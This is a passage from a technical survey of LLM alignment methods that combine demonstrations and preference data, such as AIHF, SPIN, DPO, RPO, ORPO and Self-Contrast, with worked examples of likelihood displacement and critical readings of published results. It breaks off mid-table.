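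A joint fit can't represent such a disagreement. It returns one reward, a compromise that depends on how many examples each group supplied. With 10 comparisons A gets 0.85 and with 1,000 it gets 0.35, though neither group's opinion has changed. Setting $w_1$ by hand makes the choice explicit. For the 10 comparisons, $w_1 = 10$ gives A 0.85, while $w_1 = 1$ weights both groups equally and gives A 0.60. But $w_1$ then determines whose preferences prevail, and its right value can't be inferred from any amount of data. Staged training doesn't resolve the conflict either, but it does give the groups distinct roles. The demonstrators supply a starting point and the labellers supply the direction of change, which is a sensible division for some products.

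People with the same values can still favour an answer at different rates, because they may be more reliable at writing answers than at picking one from a pair, or the reverse. Suppose experts are twice as sensitive to reward when writing as labellers are when comparing. If the experts write A 90% of the time, labellers with the same values would choose it only 75% of the time. Pooling these counts would give a wrong estimate of the reward.

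Fitting a separate reward to each dataset and testing it on the other can reveal such a conflict. If a reward predicts its own dataset well but the other badly, this suggests that a single reward is the wrong model, at least for those prompts.

### The self-play variant

Self-Play AIHF avoids training a reward model by using the policy's own log-ratio, as DPO does. With $s_\theta$ again standing for this implicit reward, the loss to minimise is

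$$-\,w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}},\;\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y) - s_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The demonstration part is essentially SPIN and the preference part is DPO, so a demonstration paired with a sample counts as one more preference pair, with weight $w_1$. Another variant, Direct AIHF, drops the samples and adds the plain likelihood of the demonstrations to the DPO loss.

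This loss measures both log-ratios against the fixed starting model, whereas SPIN uses the previous version of the policy. The demonstration pairs therefore start each round with unequal weights. Pairs that earlier rounds already separated start with less weight, and pairs the model still gets wrong start with more.

### Results on Anthropic-HH

Li and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic-HH. They used 10,000 chosen replies as demonstrations and drew preference pairs and prompts from the rest. The policies were Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and the reward model always had 1.4 billion. They scored the outputs with Beaver, the public reward model also used for scoring in the RFT experiment. The table shows average scores for the 1-billion-parameter policy, with the reported spread.

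| Method | Data used | 5,000 preference pairs | 10,000 preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preferences | 0.463 ± 0.093 | 0.474 ± 0.052 |
| IPO (a variant of DPO) | Preferences | 0.616 ± 0.076 | 0.650 ± 0.017 |
| SPIN | Demonstrations | 0.625 ± 0.048 | 0.625 ± 0.048 |
| Self-Play AIHF | Both, jointly | 0.640 ± 0.102 | 0.674 ± 0.096 |
| RLHF | Both, in stages | 0.710 ± 0.085 | 0.896 ± 0.095 |
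| Direct AIHF | Both, jointly | 0.752 ± 0.036 | 0.798 ± 0.026 |
| AIHF | Both, jointly | 1.167 ± 0.157 | 1.190 ± 0.069 |

AIHF led RLHF by 0.46 points with 5,000 preference pairs and by 0.29 with 10,000. Doubling the pairs raised RLHF's score by 0.19 but AIHF's by only 0.02, which is well within the spread. AIHF with 5,000 pairs also beat RLHF with 10,000. This pattern would be expected if demonstrations can substitute for missing preferences, and it fits the published abstract's claim that the gains are largest when the amounts of data are unbalanced. However, two ratios are limited evidence, and both had at least as many demonstrations as preferences, so the table doesn't test the case where demonstrations are scarcer than preferences.

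Joint use of the data can't explain AIHF's lead by itself, because the self-play variant also learned from both datasets jointly and still scored below RLHF in both columns. With 5,000 pairs, it was only 0.015 above SPIN, which used no preferences. AIHF also had a separate reward model and reinforcement learning on fresh samples. The comparison suggests that these mattered at least as much here, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that policies do better when a separate reward model scores fresh samples. The comparison lacks a run of AIHF without preference pairs, which would show how much the labels add once demonstrations have trained a reward model. The ranking may also depend on model size, since the self-play variant came close to full AIHF at 7 billion parameters.

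AIHF also beat RLHF at all three model sizes, whether training began from a model fine-tuned on every chosen reply or only on the 10,000 demonstrations. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with AIHF stayed closer to its starting point than the one trained with RLHF. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which has to favour the same demonstrations that shaped the starting model. The smaller shift is some evidence that AIHF's higher score did not come merely from optimising harder.

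Beaver is still the only judge in this comparison, and its scores have no natural unit, so a lead of 0.46 doesn't show how often a person would prefer AIHF's answers. The choice of demonstrations may matter too. Li and colleagues describe them as the top 10,000 chosen replies. If Beaver ranked those replies, as it did in the RFT experiment, then the demonstrations contained information about Beaver's scoring that the labelled pairs lacked, and AIHF was the method best able to use it.

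### Film reviews and simulated robots

In two further experiments, the true reward was known, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with it. In both, a policy trained on the true reward produced the data. Its best outputs served as demonstrations, and low- and medium-quality outputs from earlier in its training formed the preference pairs.

The text task was to complete IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. With 3,000 demonstrations and between 1,000 and 3,000 preference pairs, AIHF reached a higher reward than the other methods at almost every distance from the reference model. It sometimes scored lower early in training but overtook them later. Another test used 1,000 examples of each kind and compared the learned reward with the classifier on the final policy's own outputs. The distribution of AIHF's scores closely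 matched the classifier's, but the distribution of RLHF's scores did not. RLHF's reward model was trained only on low- and medium-quality reviews, so it had little basis for scoring the better ones the policy eventually wrote.

The robot tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences on three tasks in which a simulated body must move forward. The table gives the average true reward of each part of the data.

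| Task | Non-preferred | Preferred | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 |

RLHF started from a policy that had already imitated the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning failed to improve it. AIHF started from a random policy and finished ahead of both RLHF and inverse preference learning, a relative of DPO for tasks with many steps. AIHF did better because even the preferred trajectories were worse on average than the demonstrations, so a reward fitted to preferences alone had to extrapolate to expert behaviour. AIHF's demonstration term fitted its reward to examples of that behaviour as well.

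These tests support the mechanism, but their demonstrations and preference labels came from the same true reward, so the two datasets could not conflict. That assumption is the least likely to hold for data from people. Real demonstrations also aren't always better than the preferred answers. On Anthropic-HH, the demonstrations were themselves preferred replies, which leaves less of a quality gap for joint training to use.

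### Computing cost

AIHF uses more computing resources than RLHF when it repeats steps that RLHF performs once. Each round needs new samples and further reinforcement learning, and the reward model must stay trainable throughout. PPO usually also trains a critic, a network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial answer. Zeng and colleagues note in their tutorial that the critic uses extra memory, and that learning an explicit reward from samples requires more memory and generation than SPIN does.

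Li and colleagues ran their experiments on eight A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each, and they could not run the PPO version at 7 billion parameters. Standard mixed-precision training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state. By a rough calculation, a policy, reward model and critic of that size would need about 336 gigabytes if all three stayed in memory, more than the GPUs' combined 320. For the larger model they replaced PPO with an online form of DPO, which samples several answers per prompt, scores them with the reward model, and trains the policy to prefer the best to the worst. This removes the critic but keeps the repeated sampling. They give no running times, so we can't tell whether RLHF with the same amount of compute would have closed the gap on Anthropic-HH.

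### The unified formulation

In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues use the same objective to organise the field. They ask why standard pipelines learn rewards only from preferences, and why training has separate stages if SFT and reward modelling both maximise the likelihood of human choices. Their formulation replaces $w_1$ with two weights, $\gamma$ on the demonstrations and $\alpha$ on the preferences. Setting either weight to zero, or replacing the reward model with the policy's log-ratio, gives methods that other researchers developed separately.

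| Data | Separate reward model and reinforcement learning | Policy's log-ratio as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations ($\alpha = 0$) | Inverse reinforcement learning, as in RFT | SPIN |
| Preferences ($\gamma = 0$) | RLHF | DPO |
| Both | AIHF | Self-Play AIHF |

The right-hand column drops the middle column's requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward, which is the same step that separates DPO from RLHF. Zeng and colleagues identify the last cell with Self-Play with Adversarial Critic (SPAC), which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. But Zeng and colleagues classify SPAC as a preference-only method in their experiments, so the match is best read as one between formulas.

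The tutorial adds little independent evidence for AIHF. Five of its authors also wrote the AIHF paper, and it repeats that paper's scores for the reward models.

Its practical algorithm also differs from the objective. The objective maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, but the algorithm passes the gap between demonstration and sample through a log-sigmoid, as it does for labelled pairs. This changes what training converges to, even with unlimited data and fresh samples.

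Take demonstrations alone, with two answers, a uniform reference, $\beta = 1$ and an expert who writes A 90% of the time. Maximum likelihood gives A a probability of 0.90. Under the log-sigmoid, let $q$ be A's probability. Pairs with A as the demonstration and B as the sample occur with frequency $0.9(1-q)$ and carry weight $1-q$, while the reverse pairs occur with frequency $0.1q$ and carry weight $q$. The two pressures balance when

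$$0.9\,(1-q)^2 = 0.1\,q^2,$$

which gives $q = 0.75$. The policy stops halfway, in log-odds, between the reference and the expert. With the lower penalties that are common in practice the difference shrinks, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy settles at 0.88.

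## Adding demonstration likelihood to a preference loss

The cheapest way to learn from demonstrations and preferences together needs no reward model and no samples from the model in training. It adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss with a weight $w$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

In Direct AIHF, the version that Li and colleagues tested, $\mathcal{D}$ is a separate set of demonstrations. Most other methods, including Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization for mathematics, take $\mathcal{D}$ from the preference pairs and use each preferred answer as a demonstration too. The SFT term needs no self-generated negatives, because raising the probability of the demonstrated answer already lowers the total probability of all other answers.

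### What each term does to the two answers

Take a pair whose preferred answer $y_w$ is also the target of the SFT term, and write $\Delta = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the gap in implicit reward. A training step then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\big(\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta) + w\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) \;-\; \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x).$$

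The DPO part of the gradient has the same coefficient for both answers, which starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the gap widens. The SFT term adds a constant $w$ to the upward push on the preferred answer.

The SFT term doesn't contain $y_l$, but training on it still changes the probability of $y_l$. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen replies in Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the chosen ones. Both replies answer the same prompt in similar language, so making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too. Because of the same overlap, lowering the probability of $y_l$ in DPO can also lower that of $y_w$.

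### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training even as the preference loss falls. Both the preferred and non-preferred answers can lose probability while the gap between them widens, as happened with SPIN. This is harmless if the probability shifts to paraphrases of the preferred answer, but harmful if it shifts to answers that mean the opposite.

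A small example shows how the second case can arise. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the token's vector and a hidden vector that summarises the text so far, so changing the hidden vector changes every token's score. Suppose these vectors have only one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and that a preference pair ranks "No" above "Never". Shifting the hidden vector by $t$ changes the three scores by $-2t$, $-t$ and $+t$. DPO can widen the gap between "No" and "Never" only by increasing $t$, which also raises the score of "Yes". The table uses $\beta = 1$ and assumes that training changes only $t$.

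| Training | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (non-preferred) | "Yes" (in neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| DPO, $t = 1$ | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| DPO, $t = 3$ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| DPO plus SFT, $w = 1$, at the optimum | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| DPO plus SFT, $w = 5$, at the optimum | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

At $t = 1$, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, and "No" is more than five times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely. But "Yes" is now the most likely answer. DPO has no stopping point here because widening the gap between "No" and "Never" always lowers its loss, but adding the SFT term creates one. With $w = 5$, the SFT term keeps "No" at its original probability, but "Never" also keeps most of its own, so the model has learned little from the preference.

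Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, ran SFT on the preferred one-token answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. With "No" preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. In Llama-3-8B, training "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as "yes". Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers or the SFT stage. But it also occurred in models without that SFT stage, and limited capacity and long answers are unlikely to explain it when training uses one prompt with one-token answers.

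Their theory treats the hidden vectors as freely trainable, as the example does. For one-token answers, the preferred token tends to lose more probability the more closely its vector aligns with the non-preferred token's vector. Other tokens gain more probability the more closely their vectors align with the difference between those two vectors. In the example, this difference is +1, which points towards "Yes".

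For longer answers the hidden vectors matter too. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the non-preferred one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 picks the better and worse answers. They ran DPO separately on low- to high-scoring sets of 512 pairs. Preferred answers lost more probability as the scores rose, and gained probability on the lowest-scoring pairs. Simpler measures of similarity, such as the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the losses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers also lose probability on test data, not only on training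 examples.

### When both answers come from the model

Pairs that a model generates itself are especially prone to this problem, because its answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers sampled from each model, with refusals preferred. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts.

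Adding an SFT term prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer. So, at least in this task, better pairs would avoid the problem that the SFT term corrects. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO regularly improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is often benign.

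### Pessimism about an uncertain reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the same combined loss from a different concern. A reward fitted to a limited set of comparisons is unreliable for answers unlike those in the data, and a policy that maximises it will favour whichever of those answers it overrates. They therefore look for the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward, chosen to make the policy look poor while still fitting the comparisons:

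$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\; \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ supplies baseline answers, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. In the experiments, the baseline answers are the preferred answers in the data.

Under some regularity conditions one can swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the usual $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its reward less the penalty equals $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. Subtracting the baseline answer's reward leaves

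$$\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y_0) = -\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_0|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0|x)},$$

which is $\beta$ times the SFT loss on the baseline answer, plus a constant. Replacing $r$ with the implicit reward turns $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$ into the DPO loss. The result is the combined loss with $w = \eta\beta$, which Liu and colleagues call regularized preference optimization (RPO).

The useful part is $\log Z_r(x)$, which grows when the reward overrates any answer that the reference model might give, including answers that no labeller saw. Minimising it lowers those estimates. Maximum-likelihood IRL gets its demonstration term from the same expression. Before the last substitution, the objective is the same as AIHF's, with $w_1 = \eta\beta$ and the baseline answers as demonstrations. This gives the joint fit a second justification that doesn't assume demonstrators and labellers choose by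 the same rule. It requires the comparisons to cover the baseline answers, which they do automatically if those are the preferred answers but may not if those are a separate set of demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with $N$ comparisons, the learned policy's shortfall relative to any policy that the data covers well is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the proof, they set $\eta$ and $\beta$ each roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the weight $w$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. This makes sense because the weighted term guards against uncertainty and should matter less as comparisons accumulate. But the constants grow exponentially with the range of the reward, so a developer can't use the theorem to choose the weight.

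In both accounts, probability can move to answers that nobody compared. If this happens because there is too little data, more comparisons should help, but if the cause is similarity within pairs, more pairs of the same kind won't. The refusal experiment supports the similarity explanation, because discarding 95% of the pairs fixed a problem that the full set had caused. The task was narrow, though, and scarce data could still matter elsewhere.

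In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, the preferred answers kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO, so the term does work as an anchor. Its effect on quality is harder to see. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, and had GPT-4 compare the outputs on 150 prompts each. RPO's win rates against DPO were 56% and 54%, with a standard error of about 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers to 805 prompts with its own, the length-adjusted win rates were:

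| Model | Starting model | DPO | RPO | Released DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% | 13.20% |
| Gemma-based | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% | 14.78% |

RPO also scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench in both cases, and this consistency is mildly encouraging. But the released Mistral-based model, zephyr-7b-beta, was also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and scored 8 points below Liu and colleagues' DPO run. Ordinary differences in training settings evidently affected the score several times more than the added term did.

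### A fixed weight against a shrinking one

Liu and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.005$. At the start of training, when DPO's coefficient is $\beta/2$, the SFT term adds only 1% to the push on the preferred answer, whatever the value of $\beta$. But DPO's coefficient shrinks as the pair separates, while $w$ stays constant. The two are equal when $\Delta$ is about 5.3, and the SFT term is stronger beyond that.

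*Rethinking DPO* (2025) treats this as a flaw. It argues that a fixed weight lets the SFT term increasingly dominate, which moves the model away from the reference distribution and raises the risk of overfitting. The objection is persuasive for large weights. With a small weight, the SFT term dominates only on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, where DPO provides little further training signal and displacement may already have caused harm.

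A developer could also give each example its own weight. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) does this for a model that must choose between calling a tool, answering directly, asking a follow-up question and reporting that the right tool is missing. The method sets a floor under the average log-probability per token of the correct response and a ceiling over that of each wrong one. Subject to these limits, training keeps the model close to a reference policy. Each example has a multiplier that grows while the model violates its limit and shrinks once the model more than satisfies it. The method can also loosen the limit, with a penalty, for examples that are mislabelled or unusually hard. The floor rules out displacement directly, because a wide gap can't compensate for an improbable correct answer. Hounie and colleagues report fewer severe violations with performance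 largely preserved, but they tested only small language models.

### ORPO: preference as a small addition to SFT

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), the method that Hong and colleagues introduced, reverses the balance. SFT is the main loss and the preference term a minor correction. Training starts from a pretrained model, with no separate SFT stage and no reference model. Let $p_\theta(y|x) = \pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ be the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, where $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and let $\text{odds}_\theta = p_\theta/(1-p_\theta)$. The loss is

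$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w|x) + \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w|x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Averaging over tokens limits the influence of an answer's length. *RainbowPO* (2024), which describes many DPO variants in a common notation, classifies this averaging as a form of length regularisation.

Hong and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. These weights make the preference term small compared with the SFT term. If both answers have $p_\theta = 0.37$, an SFT loss of 1 per token, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ the preference term pushes $\log p_\theta$ up for the preferred answer and down for the non-preferred one with a coefficient of about 0.08, compared with 1 for the SFT term. Hong and colleagues argue that a mild penalty is enough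 because it only has to stop SFT from raising the probability of the non-preferred answer along with that of the preferred one. With so much weight on the preferred answer, displacement should rarely be a problem. But ORPO also relies on the preferred answers, instead of a reference model, to keep the policy from drifting, so it depends heavily on their quality.

Mistral 7B fine-tuned with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone won 11.3% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons without length adjustment. Zephyr-7b-beta, which went through SFT on UltraChat and then DPO, won 11.0%. The standard error is about 1 point, so the two are effectively tied, but ORPO needed only one stage and less data. ORPO's lead on Phi-2 was larger, 6.4% against 0.8% for SFT followed by DPO, but the baseline was weak. The same SFT and DPO recipe applied to Llama-2 produced outputs that the benchmark couldn't score.

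### The Direct AIHF ablation

Li and colleagues tested three weights for Direct AIHF on a 7-billion-parameter model. They started training from mistral-7b-sft-beta and used 61,100 UltraFeedback pairs as preferences and 208,000 UltraChat dialogues as demonstrations. The table gives scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the last column is calculated from their results.

| Method | Average of six | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average without TruthfulQA |
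|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.19 | 53.17 | 39.20 | 65.19 |
| Direct AIHF, $w_1 = 0.0001$ | 64.28 | 60.03 | 39.80 | 65.14 |
| Direct AIHF, $w_1 = 0.001$ | 63.80 | 58.73 | 36.84 | 64.82 |
| Direct AIHF, $w_1 = 0.01$ | 63.46 | 57.55 | 36.61 | 64.64 |

The smallest weight did best. Even a small weight can add a lot to the loss, because the log-likelihood in Direct AIHF's formula is a sum over tokens. A 300-token demonstration with an average loss of 1 per token contributes 300, so the weighted term is 3 at $w_1 = 0.01$ and 0.03 at $w_1 = 0.0001$. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so at the largest weight SFT is the main part of the loss in size.

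However, the size of a loss doesn't determine how strongly it moves the model, and DPO's gradient also contains summed log-probabilities, multiplied by $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, this coefficient starts at 0.05. The three weights are a fifth, a fiftieth and a five-hundredth of that starting value. The coefficient shrinks as $\Delta$ grows, and falls below the three weights when $\Delta$ reaches 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. These ratios somewhat understate the SFT term, because DPO subtracts the gradients of two similar answers, which largely cancel. Even so, $w_1 = 0.0001$ should have little influence until late in training. If the training code averages the log-likelihood over tokens, as many SFT implementations do, the SFT term's influence would be hundreds of times smaller still.

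This makes the 1.1-point gain over DPO puzzling. A run with almost no SFT term should score almost the same as DPO, which is the same loss with $w_1 = 0$. It does on five of the six benchmarks, with averages of 65.14 and 65.19. The whole gain comes from TruthfulQA, where the score rises by 6.9 points at the smallest weight and then falls as the weight grows. If the demonstrations were making the model more truthful, giving them more weight should have helped. Chance or some other difference between the runs is at least as likely to explain the gain.

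Li and colleagues describe the improvement over the baseline as robust. All three averages exceed DPO's, but none does when TruthfulQA is excluded. The decline at larger weights comes mostly from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and a GSM8K score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the ranking of the weights is uncertain.

A small optimal weight would still be unsurprising here. The starting model had already learned from these demonstrations during SFT, and DPO's reference model carries that learning into the preference stage. Repeating them mainly pushes the model towards text it has already fitted. The demonstrations also come from a separate dataset, so they support the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback pairs only indirectly. The ablation therefore supports using a small weight after SFT on the same data. It provides little evidence about a model fresh from pretraining, for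 which ORPO gives the likelihood term most of the weight.

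## Which self-generated samples make useful negatives

SPIN treats every answer the model generates as a negative. Some of these answers expose a fault the model still has, but others differ from the demonstration only in wording or are just as good as it. A developer can choose which model generates the negatives, how recent that model is, how many negatives to use per prompt and which to discard. Sampling also produces good answers, so a developer could train on those instead of using negatives.

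### Negatives or just more good answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared training Llama 2 70B on pairs of its good and bad answers with training it on good answers alone. In the first method, the model answers each prompt four times, grades its answers out of 5, and learns by DPO from pairs of its best and worst answers. After one round with 3,964 pairs, it won 49% of comparisons with an SFT baseline and lost 14.5%, with GPT-4 as judge. In the second method, they added only answers that the model had graded 5 out of 5 to the SFT data. With 11,254 of these, more than three times the 3,200 human-written examples used to train the baseline, the new model won 29% of comparisons and lost 30%. They found no configuration in which adding good answers helped.

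Length may account for some of the difference. Answers grew about 40% longer in the DPO round, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

There is also a simple reason for a model to learn little from its own good answers. The gradients of its log-probability average to zero over its own samples. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction $p$ of the samples for a prompt, and let $\bar g_{\text{acc}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{rej}}$ be the average gradients of the accepted and rejected ones. Then

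$$p\,\bar g_{\text{acc}} + (1-p)\,\bar g_{\text{rej}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar g_{\text{rej}} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\bar g_{\text{acc}}.$$

Raising the probability of accepted answers and lowering that of rejected ones therefore move the model in the same direction at first, but not equally far. If the judge accepts 90% of samples, a rejected answer moves the model nine times as far on average as an accepted one. If the judge accepts 10%, the ratio reverses. This holds only for the first step on fresh samples, but it suggests that negatives are most useful on prompts the model already handles well.

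Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, isolated the effect of negatives by training two versions of one model with LoRA, which updates only a small add-on to a frozen network. They trained the first version on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and the second on incorrect answers. Their likelihood-ratio model, Likra, scores each option in a test question by its log-likelihood under the first version minus its log-likelihood under the second.

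Hamdan and Yuret's main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions split into 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. SFT on correct answers raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 60% to 66%, and Likra reached 81%. Going from 64 to 128 negatives added nearly 15 points in eight updates, while doubling the number of positives added less than 1 point on average. The claim that a negative can be worth ten positives is based on this result and applies only between about 64 and 256 examples. Replacing the first version with the untouched pretrained model gave a similar learning curve. They conclude that the negatives bring out knowledge the model already has, since a few hundred wrong answers can't teach it much science.

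The most useful negatives were plausible wrong answers taken from the same question's options, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?" Answers to other science questions helped less, and unrelated text helped least. SFT had barely lowered the likelihood of the plausible wrong answers, so there was more to gain from learning to recognise them. But even unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%, above SFT alone, so some of Likra's gain probably comes from the subtraction itself, which partly cancels the effect of common wording and anything else that makes an option likely regardless of the question.

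These results only partly carry over to free generation. Likra has to rank a few given options, whereas a model that writes its own answers has to avoid every wrong one. Hamdan and Yuret note that Likra can't easily generate text. They also knew that every negative was wrong, because it came from the test's own list of options. Likra trains each version only to raise the likelihood of its own kind of answer, never to lower the likelihood of others, so it avoids the likelihood displacement that can occur in DPO and SPIN.

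### Own samples against another model's

Lowering the probability of an answer the model would almost never give frees almost no probability for better answers. Another model's mistakes can still help if what the model learns from them generalises, but the model's own samples are answers it does give.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared a range of fine-tuning methods on small illustrative problems and full-scale language models. Methods that sample from the current policy, or that lower the likelihood of some answers, generally beat methods that do neither. Tajwar and colleagues describe both techniques as mode-seeking, meaning that they concentrate the policy on a few good kinds of answer. On-policy sampling and negatives therefore partly serve the same purpose, and a method that lacks one can still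 benefit from the other.

Self-Contrast, which Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, introduced, relies on both self-generated negatives and a filter. It has four steps:

1. Run SFT on the demonstrations.
2. Sample 32 answers per prompt from the SFT model, or 64 if the run will use 16 negatives.
3. Convert each answer to a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and discard the answers most similar to the demonstration.
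4. Pick some of the remaining answers at random, pair each with the demonstration, and run DPO.

They tested it on Mistral-7B with about 16,000 to 18,000 prompts from each of three datasets: UltraChat, Anthropic-HH and Nectar. Nectar gives seven ranked answers per prompt, and they used the top one as the demonstration. On Anthropic-HH, they used a public reward model to measure how often the trained model's reply beat the dataset's preferred one.

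| Method | Negatives per prompt | UltraChat, MT-Bench | Nectar, MT-Bench | Anthropic-HH, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| DPO on labelled pairs | 1, from the dataset | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| SPIN, one round | 1, unfiltered | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| Self-Contrast | 1, filtered | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Self-Contrast | 8, filtered | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Self-Contrast | 16, filtered | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

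Liu and colleagues' table doesn't by itself support their claim that using the model's own outputs as negatives plays a crucial role in beating DPO on labelled pairs. SPIN also uses the model's own outputs, and it scored below labelled DPO in all three columns. The Nectar column is the most informative, because every method uses the top-ranked answer as the preferred one and only the negative changes. In that column, unfiltered samples from the model did worse as negatives than lower-ranked answers from the dataset, while filtered samples did slightly better than those answers. Using the model's own samples may well be an advantage, but in these results the advantage appeared only with filtering.

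### What a stale sample no longer corrects

Suppose the model omits the deadline from 50 of every 100 emails to the professor. After some training, it omits the deadline from only 5 of every 100 but now opens 30 with a long apology. If training continues with the old samples, half the pairs still correct the missing deadline and none corrects the apologies. The DPO loss also gives little weight to pairs the model already separates by a wide margin, so most of the old deadline pairs have almost no effect. This is consistent with SPACE, where performance from repeated passes over old samples levelled off below the performance reached with new samples.

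Methods that draw fresh samples usually label them with a separate reward model, so it is hard to attribute any gain to freshness alone. Swamy and colleagues drew attention to the reward model's role, and Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried to measure it in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic-HH, using one "golden" reward model for both labels and evaluation. Ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs had an average win rate of 63.3% against two sets of reference answers. Three rounds of DPO on fresh samples, labelled by a reward model fitted to the same fixed pairs, reached 72.7%.

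They then kept the old pairs but replaced their all-or-nothing labels with a mixture of the original label and the fitted reward model's estimated probability. This raised DPO to 68.0%, closing about half the gap without any new samples. The abstract calls the method comparable to iterative DPO, but it trails by 4.7 points, so fresh samples could still matter considerably.

Fresh samples also make bad labels more harmful. Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the original preference labels and repeated the experiment.

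| Labels flipped | DPO on fixed pairs | DPO on fresh samples, after three rounds | Fixed pairs with softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|
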